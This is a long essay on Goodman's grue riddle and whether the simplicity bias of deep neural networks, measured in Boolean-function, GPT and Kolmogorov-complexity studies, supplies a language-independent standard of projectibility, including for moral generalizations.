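# Simplicity bias in deep networks as a standard of projectibility

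## Goodman's riddle and the argument from networks' bias

A predicate or generalization is projectible when its past instances give reason to extend it to new cases. The term comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who argued in the 1940s and 1950s that the same evidence supports rival generalizations equally well, and that which of them counts as simpler depends on the language used to state them. A similar problem arises with deep neural networks. Many rules fit any given set of training examples, yet trained networks tend to end up with rules that score as simple on several measures. Computer scientists call this tendency simplicity bias. If it does not depend on anyone's language, it might supply a standard of projectibility that does not rest on linguistic habit, for moral concepts as well as for colours.

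### From Hume's problem to grue

Bread has nourished people so far, and they expect the next loaf to nourish them too. In 1739, David Hume asked what justifies this inference. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs his argument as a dilemma. The inference relies on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic alone cannot establish this principle, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because every argument from experience to the future already assumes it. Hume concluded that people make the inference out of custom or habit, not reason.

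Goodman thought this basically right but incomplete, since people do not form a habit from every regularity they meet. Cohnitz and Rossberg, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, point out that a piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, whereas a man in a room who happens to be a third son does not support the claim that every man in the room is a third son. The two claims have the same grammatical form, so grammar cannot explain why instances confirm only the first.

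Goodman's best-known example compares two hypotheses that differ in a single word. Suppose that every emerald examined so far is green, and pick some future moment T. Call a thing grue at a time if it is green and the time is before T, or if it is blue and the time is T or later. (Goodman's own definition depends on whether someone examines the stone before T, so no emerald has to change colour, but the riddle is the same.) Every emerald examined so far was therefore grue as well as green. The evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, yet the two hypotheses disagree about every emerald from T on.

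Waiting for T to pass does not solve Goodman's riddle. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, set T at the start of 2020. That date has passed and emeralds are still green. This rules out the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue with T set at that date, but not the same hypothesis with T set at any date still to come.

The obvious complaint is that grue is a trick, a colour word with a date hidden inside it. Goodman's reply needs a mirror-image word, bleen, and an imaginary community whose basic colour words are grue and bleen. English speakers define the strange words like this:

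- A thing is grue at a time if it is green and the time is before T, or it is blue and the time is T or later.
- A thing is bleen at a time if it is blue and the time is before T, or it is green and the time is T or later.

The other community, meeting English for the first time, defines the English words like this:

- A thing is green at a time if it is grue and the time is before T, or it is bleen and the time is T or later.
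- A thing is blue at a time if it is bleen and the time is before T, or it is grue and the time is T or later.

All four definitions are correct, and they have the same length and structure. Swapping "green" with "grue" and "blue" with "bleen" turns the English speakers' pair into the other community's pair. For that community, the definition of "green" is the one that mentions a date. A proposal that goes back to Rudolf Carnap would admit into induction only predicates whose definitions mention no particular time or place. But this rule cannot sort the predicates until someone has chosen the basic vocabulary. It would also exclude legitimate scientific concepts. As Chris Swoyer notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Relativism*, the concept of occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang refers to a time and is useful in cosmology.

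Simplicity doesn't settle the matter either, because which hypothesis is simpler depends on the language. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives an example in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), with T at the start of 2030. The rival hypothesis is longer in English (emeralds are green before 2030 and blue afterwards), but in the other language it is just "all emeralds are grue", and the familiar hypothesis becomes the longer one (emeralds are grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards). Aaronson replies that people whose basic concepts fit the world badly should expect clumsy descriptions and bad predictions. That is hard to dispute, but nobody has found out which concepts fit the world except by projecting from the past, and both languages describe the observations made before T equally simply.

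The problem is not limited to colours. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, describes a way to shorten any scientific theory, however contrived, by introducing a new symbol, Ξ, defined so that the whole theory reads Ξ = 0. (If the theory consists of two equations in real numbers, A = 0 and B = 0, Ξ can be defined as A² + B².) The theory then has only one hypothesis, and no theory can be shorter. Scorzato believes there is a solution, which requires a theory to list the quantities that people can measure directly, but concedes that no solution has won wide acceptance in the 70 years since Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955).

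### Goodman's answer: entrenchment

Goodman's own solution relies on entrenchment. A predicate is entrenched to the degree that people have projected it in the past, either under that name or under any other that picks out the same things, so a French speaker's predictions about what is *vert* count in favour of "green". When two hypotheses conflict, and each has some positive instances, no counterexamples, and some cases still unexamined, the one with the better entrenched predicates overrides the other. A hypothesis is projectible if it meets those three conditions and overrides every hypothesis that conflicts with it. People have made many predictions with "green" and practically none with "grue", so "all emeralds are green" overrides "all emeralds are grue". If neither of two conflicting hypotheses has the better entrenched predicates, and nothing else overrides them, Goodman classes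 both as nonprojectible, and his theory does not decide between them.

Few philosophers have taken entrenchment seriously as a solution. A predicate's history of use looks accidental, and citing it seems to describe which predicates people project without explaining why they should. Dorst thinks this dismissal is too quick, because the riddle involves two tasks. The first is to distinguish projectible predicates from the rest, which entrenchment may well do. The second is to explain why anyone should trust the projectible ones. Goodman, who held that rules of inference and accepted practice justify each other, did not see this as a separate task. Most philosophers do, and a record of past use does not provide the explanation it requires.

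Dorst also raises a sharper objection, which bears on the marking-off task itself. Everything that people have correctly called green so far has also been grue. To say that the long history of "green" has entrenched the class of green things rather than the class of grue things, one must already know that speakers meant green all along, and their past usage fits both meanings. Facts about entrenchment are therefore no easier to get at than facts about which classes matter in nature.

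Entrenchment also offers little guidance on predicates that have no history in human language. Cameron Buckner connects this problem to machine learning in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). Image-recognition networks rely partly on features that make no sense to humans, which leaves the networks open to adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. Researchers who ask whether such features are fit for prediction are asking Goodman's question about predicates that no human community has projected.

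### What a network is, and why its training data leave so much open

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) introduces machine learning with the example of a shopper who wants to predict whether a mango is good from its colour and softness, each expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Every possible mango is then a point in a square, and every rule for judging mangoes marks a region of that square as good. Such a rule is a function that classifies every point, including those no shopper has tried.

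A neural network is a device for computing functions. The numbers that describe the mango enter at one end, pass through layers of simple units, and a verdict comes out at the other. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by adjustable factors, called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear operation to the sum. The architecture is everything that engineers fix beforehand: the number of layers, the connections between units, the choice of nonlinear operation. A setting of the weights then determines the function. The reverse does not hold, because different settings can compute the same function. (Swap two units in a layer along with all their connections, and every output stays as it was.)

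Training usually starts from random weights. Stochastic gradient descent then compares the network's outputs on a few examples with the known answers and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times. If training succeeds, the network answers every training example correctly, but what matters is whether it also answers new ones correctly.

The training examples cannot settle that. If a network's input is the answers to three yes/no questions and its output is yes or no, there are eight possible inputs and 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. If the training examples cover five of the inputs, 2³ = 8 functions still fit them. On each of the three unseen inputs, four of those functions output yes and four output no. With ten questions, and training examples for half of the 1,024 possible inputs, the number of functions that fit has 155 digits.

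An experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2017, which is central to Sterkenburg and colleagues' discussion, makes it hard to believe that networks can reach only a small and sensible portion of these functions. Zhang's group took a standard collection of labelled images and replaced the labels with random ones, so that there was nothing to learn. Networks of the usual kinds fitted the random labels almost perfectly. When trained on the true labels, the same networks fitted those too, and also did well on new images. So training can reach functions that amount to memorized noise. Many badly behaved functions also fit the training images with their true labels, yet training does not usually arrive at one of them. Whatever steers it elsewhere is the network's inductive bias, which Sterkenburg and colleagues call implicit because nobody designed the algorithms to have it.

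Grue fits into this picture without adjustment. Suppose we train a network to give the colour of an emerald from the date on which someone looks at it, and all the training dates are before T. The function that answers "green" for every date and the function that switches to "blue" at T both make no errors on the training data, so the data do not determine the network's answer for any date after T.

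### The argument from networks' bias

Networks therefore project, and they do so without having grown up speaking English. That suggests an argument:

1. Networks of many kinds share a preference for simple functions.
2. "Simple" here does not depend on a choice of language.
3. A shared preference of that kind gives reason to project what it favours.
4. The same holds for moral predicates.

If all four premises are true, a moral generalization that many kinds of network favour has a standing that habit alone could not give it.

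"Preference" in the opening premise means only a statistical tendency. One way to look for it is to set a network's weights at random, without training, and record which functions come up most often. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) reports that Mingard and colleagues did this in 2025 for functions with yes/no inputs and outputs, and found a bias toward functions with short descriptions that hardly depended on how they drew the weights. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how networks learn, describes simplicity bias as apparently inherent and ubiquitous in modern systems. This premise has the most direct experimental support of the four. The word "shared" needs scrutiny, though, because a bias peculiar to one architecture would be much like the vocabulary of one community.

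The claim that this simplicity is independent of language has a precedent that Goodman challenged. In 1960 Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein proposed that a projectible predicate is one that a single picture can represent. A patch of green paint can represent green, but grue needs a green patch and a blue one. Goodman answered that black and white cross-hatching could represent grue in a single picture. Ruling out the cross-hatching requires insisting on the customary ways of depicting things, which makes the criterion depend on custom. Dorst sees in this reply a general method for challenging any proposed criterion, which is to find an unusual reading on which grue passes and ask what besides tradition excludes that reading. Short description looks vulnerable to this method, and Sterkenburg and colleagues state that no fact about which individual functions are simple survives a change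 of encoding.

Defenders of the argument have a reply that Barker and Achinstein lacked. Which functions a network tends to compute is a fact about the network, and it stays the same whether an English speaker or a grue speaker reports it. The defence could drop the word "simple" and speak only of which functions networks tend to compute. The weakness of this reply is that someone has to decide which features of an emerald to give the network as inputs, and that decision looks rather like a choice of vocabulary.

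Even a bias that did not depend on language would not by itself be a reason to believe anything, so the argument needs its third premise. Sterkenburg and colleagues worry that people supply the reason without noticing, when researchers find a mathematical property that networks favour, call it simplicity, and so give it the authority of Occam's razor, the maxim of preferring the simpler hypothesis. Theorems in statistical learning theory link the simplicity of a whole class of rules (roughly, how few patterns the class can fit) to good performance on new data, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual function.

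Applying the standard to morals raises a difficulty that does not arise with emeralds. Suppose a learner, human or artificial, has seen many examples of people rightly keeping their promises, and in every example the person who received the promise was alive. "Keep your promises" fits the examples, and so does "keep your promises to the living". The second rule has the same form as grue, with death in place of T. Everybody agrees that projecting grue is a mistake, but many thoughtful people doubt that promises to the dead are binding. Always picking the shorter rule would therefore mean taking a side in an unresolved moral dispute.

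### What "non-arbitrary" could mean

People who hope that networks offer a non-arbitrary standard may want different things. They may want a standard that is independent of vocabulary, so that it favours the same generalizations under every translation, including translation into grue and bleen. They may want one that no person or community chose. Or they may want one that comes with a reason to think that the generalizations it favours will hold in new cases.

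A rule can easily be independent of vocabulary and still be useless for prediction. One such rule gives equal weight to every function that fits the data. Relabelling the inputs or outputs makes no difference to it, but in the example with three yes/no questions, the fitting functions split four against four on every unseen input, so the rule never favours one prediction over another.

A standard of projectibility can also easily be independent of anyone's choice. Nobody decided that "green" should become entrenched. Hume regarded inductive habit as a kind of natural instinct, and W. V. Quine later held that humans are born with a sense of which things are similar. People don't choose their instincts, but that alone does not make those instincts accurate. Hume noticed that the inductive instinct does tend to follow the course of nature, and called the match a kind of pre-established harmony.

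A reason to expect success can involve a large element of choice. The theorems about classes of rules, for example, guarantee that a rule from any sufficiently limited class will probably do about as well on new cases as on old ones, but someone has to pick the class. Like the inductive reasoning Hume examined, the theorems also assume that new cases will resemble old ones, in this case by coming from the same source. Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this is a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature.

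If different architectures share a bias that nobody designed, that is evidence that the bias is independent of choice. It is weaker evidence that the bias is independent of vocabulary, since the same engineers may describe the inputs in the same way for every architecture they try. It is not evidence that the bias leads to successful projections unless someone explains why the generalizations that networks agree on should also be the ones that hold. Projections about colour can at least be tested, because after T anyone can look at an emerald. No comparable observation would show whether promises to the dead are binding, so anyone who extends the argument to morals also has to say what a successful moral projection would be.

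## How the preference for simple functions is measured

Counting the functions that a network computes under random weights is the easy part of measuring simplicity bias. The harder parts are scoring each function's complexity and finding out whether counts from untrained networks predict which functions trained networks compute.

### From weights to functions

A network's parameters are its weights plus a constant that each unit adds to the weighted sum of its inputs. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call the correspondence between parameter settings and functions the parameter-function map. It takes a complete setting θ to a function f_θ. The map may take far more settings to some functions than to others.

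Suppose we draw θ at random from some distribution p(θ), such as a bell curve for each weight. The probability of ending up with a particular function f is

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ

The term 1[f_θ = f] equals 1 if the setting θ computes f and 0 otherwise, so the integral adds up the probability of all the settings that compute f. Researchers call P(f) the prior over functions because it describes the network before training. A network with no bias would give each of the 256 functions on three yes/no questions a probability of 1/256.

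The definition of P(f) includes neither simplicity nor any language for describing functions, which is what a defender of the argument from networks' bias would want. Researchers introduce simplicity only when they plot P(f) against a measure of complexity.

### A ceiling on the probability of complex functions

In 2018 Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis published a result about the form that such a bias has to take. It covers any procedure that turns randomly chosen inputs into outputs. For a network, the inputs are settings of the weights and the outputs are functions. The probability that an output x comes up obeys

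P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x)+b)

Here K̃(x) is a computable stand-in for K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a chosen reference machine. a and b depend on the procedure and on K̃, but not on x, so each extra unit of K̃(x) lowers the upper bound on the probability of x by the same factor.

The bound uses the same idea as Morse code, which gives common letters short signals. Anyone who knows the procedure can work out how often each output comes up, and can then build a code in which x takes about log₂(1/P(x)) bits. A description of the procedure followed by the codeword for x fully describes x, so K(x) is at most roughly log₂(1/P(x)) plus the length of the procedure's description. An output that comes up often must therefore have a short description.

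The bound holds under conditions that Valle Pérez and colleagues list:

- The procedure is simple, meaning that its description is much shorter than that of a typical output.
- There are many more inputs than outputs, so some outputs can collect more inputs than others.
- The number of possible outputs is large.
- The procedure is nonlinear, since linear ones show no bias.
- The procedure does not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs like the digits of π, which have short programs but look complex to any practical measure.

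They argue that neural networks meet all of these conditions. They call the last one the least understood, and support it mostly by noting that no function in their samples had both high complexity and high probability. The condition about simplicity is also somewhat doubtful. The instructions for running a network grow slowly as inputs are added, while the table of a function's answers doubles with each new yes/no input, so for large networks the instructions are much shorter than the table. But with seven inputs the whole table takes 128 bits, the same as sixteen characters of text, and no ordinary programming language can specify a network in so little space. Researchers have made their cleanest measurements at this size, where the theory suggests what to look for but guarantees very little.

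Even where it applies, the bound does not prove that a bias exists. It limits how common complex functions can be without requiring simple ones to be common, so a network that gave all 2¹²⁸ functions on seven inputs the same probability would also satisfy it. Dingle, Camargo and Louis showed that if a procedure of this kind has a bias, the bias follows the formula, but whether networks have one has to be measured.

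### Counting functions on seven yes/no questions

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured a network with seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes/no output. A ReLU unit outputs its summed input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Seven inputs can take 2⁷ = 128 combinations of values, and a function assigns yes or no to each combination, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The team checked that the network could compute almost all of them. They then sampled up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared.

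Some functions came up many times in the ten billion draws. If all functions were equally likely, the draws would almost certainly never have produced the same one twice. When the team ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the probability of the function at rank r closely followed the formula 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), which has no adjustable parameters. Under this formula, the most common function appears about once in 89 draws, and the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws are too few to measure probabilities much below 10⁻¹⁰, so most of that range is extrapolated. The curve barely changed when the team drew the weights from a different distribution.

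Each function's complexity is scored from its outputs for the 128 possible inputs, listed in numerical order of input as a string of zeros and ones. A function that copies its last input gives 010101..., and one that copies its first input gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. A Lempel-Ziv type compression algorithm reads along the string and adds a word to its dictionary for each new pattern. The score is the number of words, averaged over a forward and a backward reading and multiplied by log₂ 128 = 7. Strings of a single repeated digit get the lowest score, 7. All the high-probability functions had low scores.

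Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the order in which one lists the inputs is not a feature of the function, but they say it has a negligible effect as long as the order is itself simple. Even if they are right, the measurement involves a small choice of description from the start. *Solomonoff induction* adds the more general reservation that even someone who accepts that Kolmogorov complexity is objective has to admit that any actual predictor corresponds to some computable measure of description length.

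The result also holds for measures of complexity other than Lempel-Ziv. A function's probability fell as the smallest logical formula that expresses it grew, and as its output became more sensitive to flipping an input, by two measures of that sensitivity. The measures agree broadly but not perfectly, and the team left open which of them best captures the regularities of the real world. The bias is also more than a tendency to give the same output for every input, since the network still generalized better on low-complexity targets among functions that output "yes" for exactly half of their inputs.

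### Weakening the bias

A correlation between simplicity and frequency in untrained networks does not show that the bias makes trained networks succeed. Nobody had been able to change the bias much, so some other property of networks could have been responsible. Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), varied the bias in networks of tanh units, which squash the sum of their weighted inputs into the range from −1 to 1. Their main network again took seven yes/no inputs, but had ten layers of 40 units. They drew the weights from a bell curve and varied its standard deviation, σ, from 1 to 8.

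Large weights push a deep tanh network into the chaotic regime, where each layer amplifies small differences between inputs until similar inputs give unrelated outputs. The preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) shows that in the limit of infinite width, infinite depth and ever larger weights, the outputs for different inputs become independent, and every function on m inputs has the same probability, 2⁻ᵐ. A layered network therefore need not be biased toward simple functions. Real tanh networks, which have finite depth, keep some of this bias, but it weakens as σ increases. In ReLU networks the bias hardly changes with σ.

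The team then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors on them, and tested them on the other 64. They did this from 1,000 random starting points for each of a range of target functions. Ordinary gradient descent often gets stuck on this task, so they used a variant that returns more often to examples the network has recently got wrong. For comparison, they included an unbiased learner, which picks at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data and so does no better than chance on the test inputs.

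On simple targets, the σ = 1 network did well and the σ = 8 network did significantly worse. The σ = 1 network usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 network usually learned a more complex one. Both did badly on very complex targets. This is expected, because the no-free-lunch theorems imply that no learner beats another on average over all possible targets.

### Why a weaker bias fails

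The σ = 8 result is surprising because this network still strongly favours simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But there are very few of them. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so the probability of getting any function of complexity K is about 2ᴷ times the probability of getting a particular one.

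As an idealized example, suppose that complexity K runs from 0 to 128, with 2ᴷ functions at each level, and that P(f) is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ. Each level then has the same total probability, a little under 1 per cent, because the number of functions grows as fast as the probability of each one falls. A particular function of complexity 20 has a prior probability of about one in 130 million. If this function is the target and the network is trained on 64 inputs, a complex function unrelated to the target matches it on all 64 by luck with a probability of 2⁻⁶⁴, or about one in 2 × 10¹⁹. The target is therefore more than a hundred billion times as probable as all the complex functions that fit by luck, taken together.

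If the exponent is halved, so that P(f) is proportional to 2^(−K/2), a function of complexity 20 is still 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as probable as one of complexity 120. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ times as many functions of complexity 120, so together they are 2⁵⁰ times as probable as those of complexity 20. Nearly all the probability now lies with the most complex functions, and even the simplest function has a prior probability below 2⁻⁶⁴. The complex functions that fit the data by luck are together more probable than the target, whichever function the target is.

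At σ = 1 the total probability was spread almost evenly across levels of complexity, whereas at σ = 8 it was heavily concentrated on complex functions. In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function above a chosen complexity. As they raised this limit, the unbiased learner's error grew in proportion. The σ = 1 network's error hardly changed once the limit had passed the complexity of the target, because the network's own bias already made more complex functions unlikely. With 100 training inputs, a sample of 10,000 contained no σ = 1 solutions with a Lempel-Ziv score much above 70, and no σ = 8 solutions with a score much below it.

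A network needs a simplicity bias of a particular strength. Mingard and colleagues could not make the bias much stronger than it is at σ = 1, but they note that too strong a bias would make complex functions hard to find when they are needed to fit the data.

### Predicting what trained networks find

Bayes' rule turns the prior into a prediction about training. For a training set S,

P(f | S) = P(S | f) P(f) / P(S)

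P(S | f) is 1 if f gets every training example right and 0 otherwise. P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit the training data. In this picture, the data eliminate the functions that do not fit and scale up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor, so a surviving function that was a thousand times as probable as another beforehand is still a thousand times as probable afterward.

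There are 2¹²⁸ functions, too many to apply the rule to each one, so Mingard and colleagues grouped them by complexity. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the level's total prior probability, which they had measured on random networks, by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit all the training examples. A function that is wrong on a share ε of inputs fits m random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)ᵐ, so one that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs fits 64 examples about once in 850 tries.

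They compared the predictions with networks trained from 1,000 different starting points and training sets, for three targets and several sizes of training set. The predictions captured the main trends at both σ = 1 and σ = 8. The method does not guarantee this agreement, because the prior comes from untrained networks and the other number comes from the data without reference to any network. The agreement is the best evidence so far that the bias of random networks, rather than some other property that happens to accompany it, governs what small trained networks learn.

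### Does it hold for larger networks?

The obvious worry is that the network is small. The *Peer Review File* published with the paper contains a hostile report from one referee, who thought that a ten-layer network of width 40 on seven yes/no variables was so unrealistic that the paper should have named it in its title. In reply, the team compared their network to the Ising model, a grid of idealized magnets that leaves out most of the detail of real materials and still explains how magnetism arises. They wanted to explain why networks that can overfit usually do not, and this needs explaining just as much in a network with 2⁶⁴ ways to fit its training data. They also pointed out that calculations for infinitely wide networks give much the same results, and they added a test with 128 yes/no inputs. In that test, an ordinary network generalized on simple targets but not on complex ones, and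 networks with slightly larger σ did not generalize at all.

The referee was not persuaded. Two others recommended publication, one of them only after asking what the study added to existing theory about infinitely wide networks. The reply seems right about the mechanism, since a small system is enough to show how a bias can prevent overfitting. It is less convincing as evidence that the same mechanism explains the success of large networks. The team's image experiments matter more for that claim.

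Mingard and colleagues trained tanh networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST and on 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. Errors on new images rose with σ and with depth, both of which push a network toward chaos. Nobody can write out a truth table for all possible images, so the team measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, which is roughly the share of images that lie very close to an input with a different output. Raising σ from 1 to 2 shifted the prior toward functions that are complex by this measure. When the team corrupted some of the labels to make the targets more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased network shrank, as it had with the seven yes/no inputs.

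These results fit the account but support it less strongly, because the team could not calculate how well functions at each level of complexity fit the images. The Bayesian prediction, the most impressive part of the small-scale work, therefore remains untested on images. The 2023 preprint also notes that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had checked whether different complexity measures agree on popular image collections. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) still describes compression-based measures as hard to compute for neural functions, and proposes a measure based on the degree of a polynomial representation instead.

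### Language models and tables fed in as pictures

Larger models of other kinds show a similar tendency. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) studied OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. They gave GPT-2 random weights, had it generate a sequence of ten binary digits, and repeated this with fresh weights each time. They defined the complexity of a sequence as the length of the shortest block that generates it by repetition, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Untrained GPT-2 produced sequences of low complexity exponentially more often than complex ones, and the version trained on text had an even stronger bias toward simple sequences. In 100,000 samples of 100-digit sequences from each source, both versions again produced simpler sequences on average than coin-flipping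 would.

The measure is crude because it detects only exact repetition. The string 0000011111 gets the maximum score of 10, although most people would call it simple. The result for untrained GPT-2 is still valuable, because GPT-2's design is quite unlike that of the networks in the Boolean experiments and it could not have learned a preference for repetition from data.

The same team tested GPT-3 on number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas, which combine the number 2 and the position i in the sequence by addition, multiplication and integer division. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with its complexity, and larger versions of the model assigned more probability to simple sequences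 than smaller ones did. But GPT-3 was trained on vast amounts of human writing, in which simple number sequences are presumably more common than complicated ones. The experiment therefore cannot separate a bias of the architecture from the habits of the people who wrote the text, as anyone looking for a standard that goes beyond human habit would need to do.

In their remaining experiment, Goldblum and colleagues took classification tasks based on tables of data, such as predicting flight delays, and turned each column into one pixel of an image. They then trained convolutional networks on the images. Engineers design these networks for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are related, but columns in a table have no such spatial structure. The networks still predicted well on new cases. The team then calculated a guaranteed limit on the error from how far they could compress each trained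 network, and this limit accounted for most of the observed accuracy. They conclude that a general preference for simple solutions explains the success almost entirely. Compressibility is enough for such a guarantee, but it does not show that the architecture's bias alone produced the compressible solution, because gradient descent also contributed.

### Gradient descent and random sampling

Large networks are trained by gradient descent, not by drawing random weights until some fit the data. If gradient descent has strong biases of its own, the prior P(f) could be a poor guide to what trained networks do. To test this, we can compare the probability that a network with random weights computes f, given that it fits the training set S, with the probability that gradient descent, starting from random weights, arrives at f. If the two agree, the architecture mostly determines which of the functions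 that fit S the network learns, and gradient descent is mainly a fast way to search.

Valle Pérez and colleagues found close agreement for their seven-input network, with some scatter. According to an appendix, the agreement was significantly worse when they assumed a smaller spread of weights. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made a much larger comparison in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They trained between 10,000 and a million networks for each experiment, on tasks with two classes, and identified each function by the labels it gave to a fixed set of test cases. The networks included fully connected, convolutional and recurrent ones, and the data included images and film reviews. Random sampling would have taken far too long, so they estimated its results with a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that exactly matches random networks with infinitely wide layers.

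The probability that gradient descent found a function correlated strongly with that function's probability under random sampling. Among functions that fit the training data, the estimated probability under random sampling varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and gradient descent nearly always found one of the very few with the highest probabilities. The choice of optimizer and the number of examples per step had small but measurable effects. The main weakness is that the sampling was approximate, so real networks of finite width may behave differently.

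According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), Peleg and Hein (2024) repeatedly drew random weights until a network fitted its training data, and found that such networks did worse on new cases than ones trained by gradient descent. The method is so slow that they could use no more than 32 training examples. Yang and colleagues (2026) used much more data and a technique borrowed from molecular physics, and reached nearly the opposite result. In many of their models, typical weights that fit the data generalize about as well as carefully trained ones, or better, although in one case the effect disappeared when the network was wide enough.

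Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict, so they tested amounts in between. They trained on 30, 300 or 600 images of digits or clothing, using three convolutional architectures with roughly 76,000 to 152,000 weights, nearly all of which could only be +1 or −1. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate how many settings of the weights reach each level of accuracy. This algorithm is a random walk that steers away from levels it has already visited often, so it reaches even very rare ones. Among the settings that fit all the training images, they found the most common accuracy on new images and compared it with the accuracy that gradient descent achieves.

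The advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the training set grew. That would reconcile the earlier findings, because the optimizer would add considerable bias of its own with a few dozen examples, while the architecture's prior would dominate with more data. The evidence is still limited to two-valued weights and a few hundred images, which is very different from the training of a modern language model. Mingard and colleagues themselves think that much of the recent progress of models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases the optimizer introduces, beyond the simplicity bias of random weights.

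Some of those further biases may also favour simplicity. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's weights small, as many training procedures do, already amounts to a very strong preference for functions with short programs. But engineers choose how hard to push the weights toward zero. To the extent that a large model's bias comes from such choices, sampling random weights will not reveal all of it.

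## Short programs and the choice of a language

Lempel-Ziv scores are a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. K is the more general measure, because a program can use any computable regularity, not only repeated patterns. The argument from networks' bias also requires a measure that is independent of language, and K has the best claim to be one. That claim rests on a theorem from the 1960s, when Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently founded the theory of program length.

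### The invariance theorem

The length of a program depends on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs it. A universal computer can imitate any other computer once it has the right instructions. Let U and V be two such machines. Anyone with a short program for V can run it on U by putting an interpreter in front of it, a piece of code that makes U behave like V. The interpreter has the same length whatever program follows it. U therefore never needs more than that many extra bits, and the same holds in the other direction. For every object x,

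|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

where c depends on the two machines but not on x. For very large objects the choice of machine hardly matters. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits and the shortest program for x takes ten billion, the two machines disagree by at most one part in a million.

But c has no upper limit across pairs of machines. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an example. If a string s records a million coin tosses, an ordinary machine almost certainly has no program for s much shorter than a million bits. We can build a doctored machine that prints s when its input is 0, and that drops the first bit of any input starting with 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The doctored machine is also universal, since it can run any ordinary program with a 1 added to the front. Yet its shortest program for s is one bit long. If we feed each machine random bits, the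 ordinary one prints s with a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000), and the doctored one with a probability above 1/2.

The theorem still holds here, with c at about a million. It compares two machines fixed in advance, as the objects get longer. If we pick the machines after choosing a particular object, the difference can be any size, as *Solomonoff induction* points out.

### Sixteen to one

This limitation matters because Goodman's riddle is about two particular hypotheses. Suppose that "all emeralds are green" is 1 bit long in one language and "all emeralds are grue" is 5 bits long, and that the lengths are reversed in a second language. The two languages differ by 4 bits on each hypothesis, which the invariance theorem easily allows. If people give each hypothesis a prior weight of 2^(−length), speakers of the first language give green a weight of 1/2 and grue a weight of 1/32, so they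 favour green by 16 to 1, while speakers of the second favour grue by the same ratio.

Evidence from before T cannot bring the communities into agreement. Both hypotheses imply that every emerald examined before T looks green, so under Bayes' rule each community keeps its initial odds between the hypotheses, however many emeralds it examines before T.

The number 16 is not special either. *The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein 2020) shows that for any finite body of data and any finite set of hypotheses that fit it, one can choose a universal language that gives the hypotheses any desired relative lengths. Asking for the simplest language doesn't help, because each language needs an interpreter to run the others and so is the simplest by its own standard.

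### Does enough evidence remove the difference?

Defenders of program length have a reply, which relies on a method of prediction that Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Feed random bits to a universal machine U. The probability that its output begins with a given string x is

M_U(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over the programs p that make U print x, leaving out any program that merely adds unnecessary bits to a shorter one. To predict whether the next digit is 1, divide the probability of x followed by 1 by the probability of x. In effect, the data eliminate the programs that got something wrong, and the shortest survivors count most.

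Two machines give different priors, but because each machine can simulate the other, neither prior gives zero probability to anything to which the other gives positive probability. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 then implies that, with probability 1, the two sets of predictions converge as the data accumulate, so on this view the choice of language is only a temporary problem.

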